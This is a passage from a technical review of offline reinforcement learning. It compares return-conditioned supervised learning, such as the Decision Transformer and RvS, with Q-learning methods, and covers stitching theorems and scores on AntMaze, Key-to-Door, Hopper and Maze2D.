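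A Markovian RCSL method treats each step as a separate training example of a state, a return-to-go and an action. In both problems, the first-step examples are L and R, each with a return-to-go of 1. The second-step examples are L with a return-to-go of 1 and R with a return-to-go of 0. The method receives the same data either way, so it must produce the same policy.

Suppose this policy starts with L with probability $p$ when the target is 2. Its average first reward is $1-p$ in problem A and $p$ in problem B. These add up to 1, so at least one of them is no more than one half. In that problem, the policy averages at most 1.5 points out of 2, even with a perfect second step.

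A larger network or longer training would not help, because the method's training data do not include the reward for each step. A reward of 0 for the first L would identify the problem as A. Q-learning has this information because it trains on transitions that include the reward. The method could also compute the reward as the difference between the returns-to-go of two consecutive steps, but cutting the trajectories into separate examples removes the record of which second step followed which first step.

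The theorem covers methods that use only the original labels, one step at a time, so it does not rule out a repair that uses the rewards to compute better labels. A policy without memory can still act optimally in both problems, since the optimal policy needs only the state and the time step.

The guaranteed loss is also small. The construction works for any even number of steps, but the proof counts only the loss on the first step, so in a problem with 100 steps it guarantees a loss of only half a point out of 100. A real method could do much worse, but the theorem does not show that it will.

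### Transformers with a longer memory

This proof does not apply to a Decision Transformer, because the model keeps the steps of a trajectory together and can use changes in the return-to-go from one step to the next. *Free from Bellman Completeness* proves a separate theorem for this case. The theorem applies to any context length, but it assumes, as in the previous section, that a policy treats an unseen history as a mixture of logged histories that end in the same state.

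The counterexample is again very small. The agent passes through $s_1$ and then $s_2$, whatever it does. In each state, action $a_2$ pays 1 and action $a_1$ pays 0, so the best return is 2. The logs contain two trajectories:

1. Take $a_1$, then $a_2$, for a return of 1.
2. Take $a_2$, then $a_1$, for a return of 1.

At $s_1$, the logs pair a return-to-go of 1 with each action equally often, so the network learns to choose each with probability one half. The user then asks for a return of 2, which never occurs in the logs. The only logged input that ends in $s_1$ has a return-to-go of 1, so under the assumption the policy still chooses each action with probability one half. It therefore starts with the wrong action half the time and averages at most 1.5.

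The training loss does not imply the assumption. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* points out that asking for a return far above those in the data requires the policy to extrapolate, and the training objective does not constrain what the policy does then. *Free from Bellman Completeness* defends the mixture as a natural form of interpolation, and defends the restriction to histories with the same last state on the grounds that the states of a generic problem are unrelated.

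But real networks are useful because they carry patterns from one state to another, and this counterexample contains such a pattern. At $s_2$ in the logs, a return-to-go of 1 goes with $a_2$ and a return-to-go of 0 goes with $a_1$. A network that learned the rule "when the target is higher, take $a_2$" and applied it at $s_1$ would choose correctly and stitch the two trajectories together. The assumption excludes this by definition. The result also depends on sampling actions, because a program that always took the most probable action would face a tie at $s_1$ and might choose correctly by luck.

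Experiments give the assumption some support as a description of what networks tend to do. In the stitching tests by Brandfonbrener and colleagues, RvS and the Decision Transformer both responded to unseen targets by reproducing logged behaviour, roughly as such a mixture would. This evidence is limited because it comes from two datasets in one simulation.

So the theorem about Markovian policies is solid, but the one about transformers is best read as a conditional claim that a transformer can't reliably stitch if it treats an unfamiliar target as a blend of familiar ones. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a recent overview, still calls stitching the Decision Transformer's central limitation, but says only that such a model "may not invent it reliably" when no trajectory contains the complete combination.

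### What Q-learning needs in return

Dynamic programming also has demanding conditions. The Q-learning examples so far used a table with one entry for each state and action. Large problems need a neural network, and the usual guarantees then depend on which functions the network can represent.

One natural condition is realizability, meaning that the network can represent the optimal Q-function. This is not enough. Q-learning gets to the optimal Q-function through a series of updates, and the network has to fit the result of every update along the way. The Bellman operator $\mathcal{B}$ performs one such update on a whole Q-function:

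$$(\mathcal{B}Q)(s,a) = r(s,a) + \mathbb{E}_{s'}\left[\max_{a'} Q(s',a')\right]$$

A class of functions $\mathcal{F}$ is Bellman complete if $\mathcal{B}Q$ belongs to $\mathcal{F}$ whenever $Q$ does, so that updating any function the network can represent gives another function it can represent. Without this property, each update may introduce an error that the next update passes on to earlier states.

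A table is always Bellman complete because it can hold any set of values. A larger neural network, however, doesn't necessarily come closer to meeting the condition. Extra neurons let the network represent more updates, but they also add new functions whose updates it must be able to represent. RCSL, by contrast, only needs a network that can represent the policy, and extra neurons can only make that easier.

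*Free from Bellman Completeness* proves a version of this contrast that favours RCSL. It compares networks with a single hidden layer on LinearQ, a family of deterministic problems with about $3u$ states for a size parameter $u$. The optimal Q-function is made of straight lines and needs only 2 hidden neurons, but the rewards for one action zigzag across roughly a third of the states. If Q-learning starts from zero everywhere, its first update produces exactly these rewards, so a Bellman-complete network must be able to represent the zigzag. Each neuron can account for at most two of the zigzag's $u-2$ bends, so the network needs at least $(u-2)/2$ neurons. This minimum grows in proportion to the number of states, while an RCSL policy needs 16 neurons at any size.

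In simulations with $u$ from 16 to 160, RCSL with 16 neurons earned the optimal return every time. Q-learning never did better than a naive policy that takes the same action in every state, even with $4u$ neurons. The shortfall was usually small. Before scaling, the naive policy missed the optimum by 1 point out of 66 in the smallest problem and 1 out of 642 in the largest. A few Q-learning runs did far worse, and one fell 126 points short.

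It is also unclear how much of this is due to Bellman completeness. Without completeness, Q-learning loses its guarantee but can still succeed. Networks with $4u$ neurons, well above the theorem's minimum of $(u-2)/2$, did no better than small ones. That minimum may not be sufficient for completeness, or the training may have failed for another reason. The same doubt applies to a maze experiment with expert data. At five network widths, RCSL averaged between 90 and 113, while conservative Q-learning, a common offline method, averaged between 12 and 38. The experiment shows that RCSL can do much better on such data, but it did not measure completeness.

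Brandfonbrener and colleagues compared their own bounds with an existing one for a dynamic programming method and found that neither was better in every respect. The dynamic programming bound requires at least approximate Bellman completeness, but not near-deterministic outcomes, a known target or return coverage. For the computationally efficient version of the method, the error bound shrinks with the fifth root of the number of trajectories, which is slower than the fourth root for RCSL. Another version has a bound that shrinks faster, with the square root, but that version is only theoretical.

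The LinearQ result also depends on good data. Three quarters of its logged trajectories come from the optimal policy, and the rest come from policies that each differ from it in a single state. The theorem therefore shows that RCSL can be the better choice when the logs already contain complete solutions, the same situation the return-coverage guarantee describes.

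## How do these policies perform on AntMaze and similar benchmarks?

The theorems give little information about how often real networks fail on larger problems. Most of the published evidence of these failures comes from AntMaze, a group of D4RL tasks on which Decision Transformers score close to zero in all but the smallest maze. Part of the failure must have a cause other than a lack of stitching, which is how researchers usually explain these scores.

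### A four-legged robot in a maze

Fu and colleagues built AntMaze from a simpler task, Maze2D, in which a ball has to reach a fixed goal in a maze. AntMaze replaces the ball with a simulated four-legged robot with eight joints, so the policy has to walk as well as navigate. The three mazes are called "umaze" (a U-shaped corridor), "medium" and "large". The robot earns a reward of 1 when it reaches the goal and 0 otherwise, so the normalised score is the percentage of test episodes in which it reaches the goal. An episode lasts at most 700 steps in the umaze and 1,000 in the larger mazes.

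To generate the logs, a planner picked a series of waypoints through the maze and a trained walking policy followed them. The datasets differ in where the runs start and end:

- In the basic umaze dataset, every run has the same start and the same goal.
- In the "diverse" datasets, the planner sends the robot from a random start to a random destination.
- In the "play" datasets, people picked the starts and destinations by hand, and the destinations need not include the test goal.

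Fu and colleagues designed AntMaze to test stitching on a robot complex enough to resemble real navigation problems. The data suit this purpose because most runs are competent trips to places other than the test goal. The controller that generated the data also stores its waypoints, so which way it turns at a junction depends on a destination that isn't recorded in the state. Similarly, in the three-state example, the action at the crossing depended on where the episode had started.

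### The scores from 2021

Kostrikov, Nair and Levine (2021) published the most common table of AntMaze scores in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning*. They ran the Decision Transformer themselves, using its developers' code and emailed instructions. All the scores below are for v0, the first release of the data.

| Task | Cloning | 10% cloning | Decision Transformer | TD3+BC | CQL | IQL |
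|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| umaze | 54.6 | 62.8 | 59.2 | 78.6 | 74.0 | 87.5 |
| umaze-diverse | 45.6 | 50.2 | 53.0 | 71.4 | 84.0 | 62.2 |
| medium-play | 0.0 | 5.4 | 0.0 | 10.6 | 61.2 | 71.2 |
| medium-diverse | 0.0 | 9.8 | 0.0 | 3.0 | 53.7 | 70.0 |
| large-play | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 15.8 | 39.6 |
| large-diverse | 0.0 | 6.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 14.9 | 47.5 |

On AntMaze, the Decision Transformer scored above zero only in the umaze, where plain behavioral cloning already reaches the goal about half the time. It is much more competitive on D4RL's locomotion tasks, where it totaled 672.6 over nine datasets, compared with 692.4 for implicit Q-learning (IQL).

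Kostrikov and colleagues conclude that dynamic programming is essential in the larger mazes because the logs there contain few or no near-optimal trajectories. Their best evidence for the value of dynamic programming comes from varying one setting within IQL. IQL learns a value $V(s)$ for each state by fitting it to the Q-values of the logged actions, with a lopsided squared error:

$$L(u) = \big|\tau - \mathbb{1}[u < 0]\big|\, u^2, \qquad u = Q(s,a) - V(s)$$

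With $\tau = 0.5$, $V(s)$ is the average Q-value of the logged actions. With $\tau = 0.9$, underestimates are weighted nine times as heavily as overestimates, so $V(s)$ moves toward the value of the best logged action. The Q-function learns from $r + \gamma V(s')$, and the policy imitates the logged actions, giving more weight to those whose Q-value exceeds $V(s)$. Raising $\tau$ therefore moves the method from evaluating the behaviour policy toward full Q-learning. AntMaze scores improved as $\tau$ increased. Varying $\tau$ within IQL is a cleaner comparison than IQL against the Decision Transformer, because those two methods differ in many other ways.

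Dynamic programming can win by a wide margin simply because the logs contain one good run among many bad ones, so such a win doesn't show that the good routes were missing. Kostrikov and colleagues compared IQL with a method that improves the policy only once, using a small U-shaped maze and 100 logged trajectories. One trajectory followed the complete optimal route, and the other 99 were random. The single-improvement method learned values that faded too quickly with distance from the goal, and its policy was poor, while IQL's values were close to optimal.

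Value-based methods have since improved. *IDQL* (2023), which combines IQL with a more expressive policy network, reported a total of 474.6 over the six tasks, compared with 378.0 for the original IQL. The paper repeats the six Decision Transformer scores from 2021, so it adds no new evidence about that method.

Brandfonbrener and colleagues ran new experiments on the umaze, medium-play and large-play datasets, testing both the Decision Transformer and RvS, the return-conditioned policy without memory. The dynamic programming methods again performed much better, and the RCSL methods failed badly in the larger mazes. Brandfonbrener and colleagues attribute this to poor return coverage and the need for stitching. The tasks have deterministic dynamics, so randomness can't be the cause.

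The ranking was different on a task where a robot hand twirls a pen and the data are 25 human demonstrations. RCSL did well, and the Decision Transformer beat IQL. With 5,000 expert trajectories for the same task, the performance of dynamic programming recovered.

### Why noisy logs favour value-based methods

*When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning Over Behavioral Cloning?* (Kumar, Hong and colleagues, 2022) gives a theoretical reason to expect rankings like those on AntMaze. It measures the quality of the logs by $C^*$, the worst-case ratio from the previous section between how often the optimal policy produces a state-action pair and how often the logs contain it. Logs from the optimal policy have $C^* = 1$.

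They assume that no trajectory earns more than 1, as is the case in AntMaze. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, their limits on how far each method falls short of optimal are

$$\text{cloning:}\ \ (C^*-1)\frac{H}{2} + \frac{|\mathcal{S}|H}{N} \qquad\qquad \text{offline RL:}\ \ \sqrt{\frac{C^*|\mathcal{S}|H}{N}} + \frac{C^*|\mathcal{S}|H}{N}$$

where $|\mathcal{S}|$ is the number of states, $N$ the number of logged transitions and $H$ the effective length of the task. The "offline RL" here is a form of Q-learning that deliberately estimates values low.

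The first term for cloning does not contain $N$, so more data of the same quality never reduces it. If $H$ is 1,000, this term reaches 1, the largest possible loss, when $C^*$ reaches 1.002. Both terms for offline RL shrink with more data. If the data come from a perfect expert, the first cloning term is zero. Kumar and colleagues prove that in this case no method can do much better than cloning without further assumptions about the task.

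"When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning Over Behavioral Cloning?" concludes that offline RL outperforms cloning, even versions that use the rewards, when rewards are sparse, the data are noisy and the task is long. AntMaze has all three properties. The paper's experiments on grid worlds, robot manipulation, mazes and Atari games support this conclusion.

But these are upper limits, so a weak guarantee for cloning does not prove that it performs badly. $C^*$ depends only on how often each single step appears in the logs, so adding many bad runs to a set of perfect ones raises it, while cutting the perfect ones into pieces leaves it unchanged. The theory therefore predicts the ranking on AntMaze whether or not the task requires stitching.

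### Some logged runs reach the goal

*Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) reports that most of the AntMaze datasets score above 10, meaning that at least about one in ten logged episodes reaches the goal. Many of these episodes may have started closer to the goal than the robot does at test time, so successful runs from the test start could be much rarer.

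A better check is to imitate only the successful runs and measure how well the resulting policy performs. Emmons, Eysenbach and colleagues (2021) did this in *RvS*, using v2, a corrected release of the data. They compared the result with a Decision Transformer and two versions of their own method, one conditioned on the return and the other on the goal's location.

| Task | Cloning successes only | Decision Transformer | RvS with returns | RvS with goals |
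|---|---|---|---|---|
| umaze | 60.0 | 65.6 | 64.4 | 65.4 |
| umaze-diverse | 46.5 | 51.2 | 70.1 | 60.9 |
| medium-play | 42.1 | 1.0 | 4.5 | 58.1 |
| medium-diverse | 37.2 | 0.6 | 7.7 | 67.3 |
| large-play | 28.0 | 0.0 | 3.5 | 32.4 |
| large-diverse | 34.3 | 0.2 | 3.7 | 36.9 |

In the larger mazes, a policy cloned from only the successful runs reached the goal in 28% to 42% of episodes. It used no value estimates, so the logs must contain complete or nearly complete routes that a network can imitate. The Decision Transformer almost never reached the goal, even though its training data included all of the successful runs.

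On the four larger AntMaze tasks, RvS with returns averaged 4.9, while cloning only the successful runs averaged 35.4. This gap is hard to explain as a stitching failure, because both methods have the same ideal policy. When every return is 0 or 1, an ideal RCSL policy with a target of 1 and a context of one step chooses each action as often as the successful runs chose it in that state, which is also what cloning those runs would learn. With unlimited data and a perfect fit, the two methods would therefore have the same difficulties with stitching.

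So most of the shortfall of RvS with returns, relative to simple imitation, must come from how the network learned or used the return. One likely reason is that successes are a minority of the data, so a network can fit most of the logs while making little use of the return. Filtering avoids this by removing the failures before training. The target return may also have been poorly chosen. Emmons and colleagues set it to 110 for AntMaze, apparently on the scale where reaching the goal counts as 100, but they trained on the average reward over the remaining time instead of the sum, so the target may not have matched the label of any successful run.

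Cloning only the successful runs still trails IQL, scoring 35.4 against IQL's average of 57.1 on the same four mazes with the older data. Stitching could account for some of this gap. IQL also learns to walk from all of the logs, including runs to other destinations, while the filter discards most of that data.

### What a return of 1 leaves out

Both versions of RvS used the same kind of network. For the goal-conditioned version, Emmons and colleagues labelled each logged step with a location the robot reached later in the same run, and at test time they supplied the goal's coordinates. This version averaged 48.7 over the four larger tasks, compared with 4.9 for the return-conditioned version. Over all six tasks it averaged 53.5, slightly above the 50.6 reported for CQL in earlier publications. IQL, which was not part of their comparison, averaged 63.0.

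Emmons and colleagues found this surprising because researchers had seen stitching as a key advantage of dynamic programming. They suggest that the spatial information in a goal helps the network generalise.

A goal location indicates which way the robot should turn, but a target return does not. A target return of 1 stays at 1 everywhere in the maze until the robot arrives, and the label 0 covers trips to every other destination. Conditioning on locations also makes every run useful for training, because even a run that misses the test goal shows how to reach the places it passed through.

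Subtracting 1 from every reward can make the return more informative, because the return-to-go of a successful run then gives the number of steps left. *Reinforcement Learning Gradients as Vitamin for Online Finetuning Decision Transformers* (2024) does this on AntMaze to provide a denser signal, but still scores the policies on the original reward. Brandfonbrener and colleagues gave their Decision Transformer targets of 1, 0.75 and 0.5, which only make sense for the original reward. If the logged returns are all 0 or 1, the targets of 0.75 and 0.5 never occur in the data.

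Emmons and colleagues acknowledge that their goal-conditioned result assumes the user knows the reward is for reaching a location, whereas the other methods only receive samples of the reward. Because the logs contain successful runs, a score of 58 in the medium maze does not show that the policy joined any runs together.

The Franka Kitchen tasks show even more clearly that return-conditioned policies can score low when no stitching is needed. Every demonstration in the "complete" dataset performs all the required subtasks in order. Plain cloning scored 65.0 on this dataset and RvS with goals scored 50.2, but RvS with returns scored only 1.5. Since the return-conditioned policy didn't have to join parts of different demonstrations, it must have failed for another reason.

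A moderate score on Kitchen is also weak evidence of stitching, because the reward counts completed subtasks and a policy can earn half the points by finishing two of the four without combining parts of different trajectories. On the "mixed" data, which contain no trajectory that completes all four subtasks in sequence, behavioral cloning scored 51.5 and both CQL and IQL scored 51.0.

### Tuning and versions of the data

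Scores for the same algorithm on AntMaze vary enough to change the conclusion. Conservative Q-learning (CQL) has at least three published totals for the six tasks:

| Where the CQL score appears | Total | Score on medium-play |
|---|---|---|
| Main comparison by Kostrikov and colleagues | 303.6 | 61.2 |
| Starting point for their experiments with further online training | 151.5 | 23.0 |
| Replication by Emmons and colleagues | 68.2 | 0.0 |

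Emmons and colleagues describe the last of these, a CQL replication, as their best attempt, using open-source code and settings from CQL's developers. It scored zero on all four larger tasks. CQL uses dynamic programming, which in principle allows stitching, so a zero on AntMaze does not prove that a method cannot stitch.

*Budgeting Counterfactual for Offline RL* (2023) points out that CQL and IQL, the two strongest methods in the older tables, used extra techniques on AntMaze. Both subtracted 1 from the rewards. IQL also reduced the policy's learning rate on a schedule and kept the randomness of the policy's actions the same in every state. Most other methods, including TD3+BC, did not use these techniques, so the older tables may understate how well TD3+BC can perform.

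Return-conditioned policies also need a target return to be chosen. On one locomotion dataset, which mixes data from a mediocre policy and an expert one, Emmons and colleagues found that a target of 100 produced a return of about 70, while a target of 110 produced about 105. No target gave a result in between. The policy had apparently learned to copy one group of demonstrations or the other, depending on the target. The researchers chose targets separately for each task and note that doing this without access to the test environment is an open problem.

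In v0, the first release of the data, some of the flags that mark the end of an episode were wrong. Q-learning uses single transitions, and early tests by Emmons and colleagues suggested that such methods tolerate the errors fairly well. Filtering and return conditioning need the return of a whole episode, so the errors could affect them more. This may partly explain why 10% cloning scored 5.4 on medium-play in the older table, while cloning only the successful runs scored 42.1 on the corrected data. The filters also differ, because a fixed 10% includes failures whenever fewer than 10% of the runs succeed.

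The Decision Transformer scored no more than 1.0 on any of the larger tasks, even with corrected data. Three groups have run it on AntMaze and found that it fails in the larger mazes. But all three used the original code, mostly with its default settings, so their results are not fully independent tests of the method.

### Where the Decision Transformer does better

Other comparisons favour the Decision Transformer in conditions that sound much like AntMaze's. In *When should we prefer Decision Transformers for Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, Bhargava, Chitnis and colleagues (2023) compared it with cloning and CQL on D4RL and on Robomimic, a set of robot manipulation tasks. They varied data quality, task complexity and the amount of randomness. *Should We Ever Prefer Decision Transformer for Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2025) says they preferred the Decision Transformer when rewards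 are sparse, data quality is low and the horizon is long.

Kumar and colleagues had given nearly the same conditions as reasons to choose value-based methods. The two conclusions are compatible because Kumar and colleagues mainly compared offline RL with cloning, not with the Decision Transformer. Sparse rewards also cause a problem for Q-learning that is unrelated to stitching. If the only reward comes at the end of a long episode, estimation errors can build up as Q-learning passes its value back through earlier steps, whereas RCSL labels every step with the final return. This helps when the logs contain whole episodes worth copying, which even "low quality" data can.

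CQL was also the only value-based method in that comparison, and its AntMaze results depend heavily on the implementation. Bhargava and colleagues found that training the Decision Transformer on five times as much data raised its average Atari score by a factor of 2.5. More data would help when successes are rare, but it would not correct the labels.

In *A Comparison Between Decision Transformers and Traditional Offline Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Caunhye and Jeewa (2025) trained the Decision Transformer, CQL and IQL to make the AntMaze robot walk efficiently without the maze. In the sparse version of the task, the best quarter of the logged trajectories received a return of 1 and the rest 0. The results are therefore relevant to whether a return of 0 or 1 is enough to explain the AntMaze scores, though they are not direct evidence about stitching.

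| Data, with returns of 0 or 1 | Decision Transformer | CQL | IQL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 87.9 | 91.6 | 84.5 |
| Medium, with earlier training runs | 66.3 | 72.0 | 42.1 |
| Medium and expert mixed | 120.6 | 103.4 | 86.0 |
| Expert | 119.3 | 120.5 | 120.6 |

The Decision Transformer did well with these coarse returns, so sparse returns alone don't make the method fail. On the mixed data it scored higher than the 90.2 it got with the ordinary dense reward, perhaps because the 0 and 1 labels separated the expert trajectories from the mediocre ones more cleanly. But successes were a quarter of the data by construction in this task, and the robot never had to choose between destinations. AntMaze has fewer successes in most datasets and many destinations, and the return distinguishes only one of them from the rest.

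### Newer benchmarks

D4RL remains the default benchmark for offline RL, according to *Minari* (2026), a project that maintains datasets for the field. The software behind the original data is no longer maintained, so *Minari*'s developers regenerated the tasks with current simulators. Because the new data differ from the old, scores on the regenerated AntMaze are not strictly comparable with those from 2021. The logs still come from a planner that sends the robot across the whole maze, so they can contain complete routes.

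*OGBench* (2024) is a benchmark for goal-conditioned offline RL that includes datasets built specifically to test stitching. It has 8 types of environment, 85 datasets and 6 reference algorithms. Its mazes include a "giant" size, and its robots include a humanoid as well as the four-legged ant.

*Generative Trajectory Stitching through Diffusion Composition* (2025) uses "stitch" datasets, in which no logged run travels more than 4 blocks of the maze. The paper reports that the start and goal at test time can be up to 30 blocks apart in the giant maze. A route of that length requires pieces of at least eight different runs, so filtering the data cannot yield a complete example to imitate. Separate "explore" datasets contain very poor trajectories that cover the maze widely.

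A low score on *OGBench*'s stitch data is much better evidence of a stitching failure than a low score on AntMaze, although a policy can still fail on the stitch data because it walks badly. The benchmark does not establish whether the Decision Transformer fails at stitching, since all six of its reference algorithms take a goal as input rather than a return.

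## Do the policies ever stitch when the answer is left out of the data?

AntMaze scores can't show whether return-conditioned policies stitch, because the logs contain complete routes that a policy can copy. A better test removes the complete solutions from the logs and leaves the pieces. Researchers have run a few such tests, all on fairly simple tasks. The result that first raised hopes for the Decision Transformer came from a graph task that looks like one of these tests, but its data contained most of the answers.

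### Shortest paths from random walks

Chen and colleagues generated a random directed graph with 20 nodes. The agent observes the number of its current node and outputs the number of the node to move to. If no edge leads there, it stays where it is. The agent loses 1 point for every step it is not at the goal, so maximising the return means finding the shortest path. The training data were 1,000 random walks of 10 steps each.

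In this experiment the model chose its own target. It learned to predict the return-to-go as well as the action, and at test time the program combined that prediction with a strong preference for short paths. If $k$ is the number of steps left to the goal and $T$ is the maximum length of a walk, the probability of choosing $k$ as the target is

$$P(k \mid \text{history}) \propto P_{\text{model}}(k \mid \text{history}) \times (T + 1 - k)^{10}$$

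With $T = 10$, a three-step path gets a weight of $8^{10}$, about a million times the $2^{10}$ given to a nine-step path. The target therefore stays realistic only if the model assigns almost no probability to path lengths too short to be possible from that node.

The generated paths were almost as short as the shortest possible ones. Chen and colleagues attribute this partly to the model reproducing shortest paths that appear as segments of logged walks, and partly to stitching. They credit stitching for the 15.8% of generated paths that match no segment of any logged walk. The rest were already in the data.

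A rough count shows why so many routes were already in the data. The graph had an "edge sparsity coefficient" of 0.1. If that means each possible edge exists with probability 0.1, a node has about two exits, and the graph has about 320 four-step paths. The walks contain about 7,000 four-step segments, or more than 20 for each path on average. Only long routes are likely to be missing, because there are about 5,000 eight-step paths and only 3,000 segments of that length.

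The 15.8% is also hard to interpret. A path counts as new if its exact sequence of nodes is missing from the logs, even if the logs contain another path of the same length between the same two nodes. A model trained to imitate the random walks without the return as input would also produce some new sequences. To show that the return had guided the model to a better route, Chen and colleagues would have needed to count the new paths that were shorter than every logged path between the same endpoints.

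Random walks also avoid the history problem, because the next step never depends on where the walk began. The data come from a single Markovian policy in a deterministic environment, which is close to the best case for the return-coverage guarantee. The experiment shows that a transformer can extract very good paths from random walks, but it does so mostly by selection.

*ALPINE* (2024), a later study of transformers that learn to find paths in graphs, reaches a more cautious conclusion. It proves that the architecture can represent a solution, but that training recovers only incomplete information about the graph. It studies language model training, so it is only indirect evidence about return-conditioned policies.

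Another experiment by Chen and colleagues includes a control that the graph task lacks. In Key-to-Door, an agent must pick up a key in one room, cross an empty room and reach a door in a third. It earns a reward at the door only if it picked up the key. The logs again come from random actions.

| Success rate | 1,000 trajectories | 10,000 trajectories |
|---|---|---|
| Decision Transformer | 71.8% | 94.6% |
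| Cloning successes only | 69.9% | 95.1% |
| Conservative Q-learning | 13.1% | 13.3% |
| Cloning everything | 1.4% | 1.6% |
| Random actions | 3.1% | 3.1% |

Random actions succeed about 3% of the time, so the smaller dataset should contain around 30 complete solutions. Cloning just those episodes worked as well as the Decision Transformer, so stitching isn't needed to explain its performance. Conservative Q-learning (CQL) did far worse because it failed to propagate the reward at the door back to the key.

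### When the usual action leads to the crossing

The point-mass experiments by Brandfonbrener and colleagues leave the answer out of the data. On stitch-easy, RvS moved up from the starting area, as the logged agents there had done, and then turned toward the goal. No logged trajectory contained that route, so RvS had stitched by the usual definition.

Return-conditioned supervised learning failed on stitch-hard, where the pieces of the route were still in the data but the most common first move had changed. Brandfonbrener and colleagues therefore attribute its success on stitch-easy to behaviour that was common in the data, not to the target return.

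The return labels explain why the target had so little influence at the start. The reward is sparse and no logged trajectory from the starting area reaches the goal, so every step there should have a return of 0. Because the action never varied with the return in that area, training did not push the network to respond differently to high and low targets. The labels do differ near the crossing, where upward movement has a return of 0 and movement toward the goal has a positive return.

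The target may therefore have made the agent turn at the crossing, even though it did not bring the agent there. Running the same policy with a target of 0 would test this, because a policy that uses the return should then keep moving up. But Brandfonbrener and colleagues set the RvS target to 0.8, 1.0 or 1.2 times the maximum return and reported the best result. For the Decision Transformer, they tried six targets, including 0, and none worked, so a badly chosen target doesn't easily explain its failure on stitch-easy.

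These results come from one simple environment, with 100 trajectories of 400 steps per dataset and three training runs per method. Comparing the datasets is still useful, because success on stitch-easy, taken alone, would have looked like evidence that return conditioning can stitch.

### Deleting the best trajectories

Yamagata, Khalil and Santos-Rodríguez (2023), in *Q-learning Decision Transformer*, instead started with an existing dataset, D4RL's medium-replay data for Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, and deleted the best X% of trajectories. On the remaining trajectories, they trained CQL, the ordinary Decision Transformer, and a Decision Transformer whose return labels they had first raised using CQL's value estimates. They then compared each method's score with that of the best remaining trajectory.

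The dataset suits the test because it records an agent's training from the start and contains few good runs. The best trajectory scores 98.6 on a scale where 100 is expert performance, but the 95th percentile is 46.4 and the 90th is 31.5. Deleting the top tenth of trajectories therefore lowers the best remaining score by about two thirds.

CQL beat the best remaining trajectory after every deletion. It did not beat the best logged trajectory in the full dataset, which was already close to expert level. The ordinary Decision Transformer never beat the best remaining trajectory. The relabelled version did better, beating the best remaining trajectory at the higher deletion levels and coming close to CQL when 40% or 50% of the trajectories were deleted.

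Deleting good trajectories also deletes good individual steps, and a policy can't stitch together steps that are missing from the data. But CQL still beat the best remaining run, so the remaining logs must have contained enough information to do so. The relabelled Decision Transformer has the same network and context window as the ordinary one, so its better scores suggest that the labels were limiting the ordinary version's performance, at least on this dataset.

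The argument in *How to Provably Improve Return Conditioned Supervised Learning?* implies that a policy asked for the best remaining return can't be expected to exceed it. The ordinary version's failure therefore tells us whether the network can extrapolate only if the target was higher than that return.

Yamagata and colleagues say they kept the original settings, which for Hopper include an expert-level target return. If they left that target unchanged as they deleted trajectories, it was more than twice the best remaining return once 5% were gone. The test would then be fair, although a target that far above the remaining returns may also degrade the network's behavior more than one slightly above them.

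Yamagata and colleagues give a small example of what could happen. From the start, one logged trajectory detours up and reaches the goal for a return of −3. Another goes right, which is the better first move, but then falls into a fail state for a return of −11. The best route combines the first move of the failed trajectory with the last move of the successful one, for a return of −2. At the start, the policy was trained only on returns of −3 and −11, so when given a target of −2 it follows the closer label, −3, and repeats the detour up.

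*Free from Bellman Completeness* instead assumes that an unfamiliar target produces a blend of logged behaviour. As the data get worse, a policy that copies the nearest label should still match the best remaining trajectory, while one that blends could fall well below it. Either policy is consistent with a Decision Transformer that never exceeds that trajectory.

Yamagata and colleagues ran the same deletions on two other simulated robots, HalfCheetah and Walker2d, and found no clear benefit from relabelling. They suggest that poor trajectories are not the only reason for the gap between CQL and the Decision Transformer on those tasks. Consistent with this, CQL reached 49.8 on the complete HalfCheetah data, above the best logged score of 42.4, while the ordinary and relabelled Decision Transformers scored 34.1 and 35.6. So the labels look like the main obstacle on one of the three robots.

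### Three explanations of a good score

A return-conditioned policy can do well because it recombines pieces to obtain the requested return, because it replays a good logged trajectory, or because it follows common behaviour that happens to work. These explanations predict different responses to changes in the data or the target:

| Change | Recombining pieces | Replaying a trajectory | Following common behaviour |
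|---|---|---|---|
| Delete all complete solutions | Still succeeds | Drops to the best remaining trajectory | Succeeds only if common actions lead to a useful crossing |
| Make a wrong action the most common | Still succeeds | Still succeeds if a complete solution remains | Fails |
| Lower the target return | Return falls | Return falls to that of another logged trajectory | Little change |

No single change distinguishes all three explanations. RvS passed the deletion test on stitch-easy but failed when a wrong action became common, so following common behaviour best explains how it reached the crossing. On Key-to-Door, common behaviour almost always fails, but the data still contain complete solutions, so a policy can succeed by replaying them.

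Changing the target return requires no new training. Chen and colleagues varied it on eight Atari and robot tasks and found a strong correlation between the requested and achieved returns on each. This shows that the policies respond to the target, but not whether they recombine trajectories or replay them, because a varied dataset offers a different trajectory to copy for each target. On Seaquest, an Atari game, the policy could exceed the best return in the dataset. But its main result there was only 2.4 on a scale where a professional player scores 100, so this is a small amount of extrapolation at a very low level of play.

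Recombination is harder than the other two because the policy has to evaluate its first step by what it will do later, whereas RCSL evaluates that step by what the logged agents did later. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (2024) describes a closely related defect, "predictor-policy incoherence", in agents built from generative models. Beyond a short horizon, these agents cannot take into account that their own policy will choose their later actions. The paper proves that repeatedly retraining the model on its own actions reduces the problem, but this requires new data, so an offline policy can't use it directly.

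Beating every logged trajectory is good evidence that a policy isn't replaying one of them, but stitching is not the only other possible cause. A network that averages over many noisy demonstrations can act more steadily than any of them. The comparison can also be unfair if the test episodes are longer than the logged ones.

### Cases where the Decision Transformer beat its data

Yamagata and colleagues report some scores for the ordinary Decision Transformer that are higher than the best score in its training data. Several come from Maze2D, the ball-in-a-maze task from which AntMaze was developed. In the "dense" version, the reward rises as the ball gets closer to the goal.

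| Task | Best logged score | Decision Transformer | CQL |
|---|---|---|---|
| umaze | 21.1 | 31.0 | 94.7 |
| medium | 12.8 | 8.2 | 41.8 |
| large | 16.9 | 2.3 | 49.6 |
| umaze, dense | −1.4 | −6.8 | 72.7 |
| medium, dense | 8.9 | 31.5 | 70.9 |
| large, dense | 14.6 | 45.3 | 90.9 |

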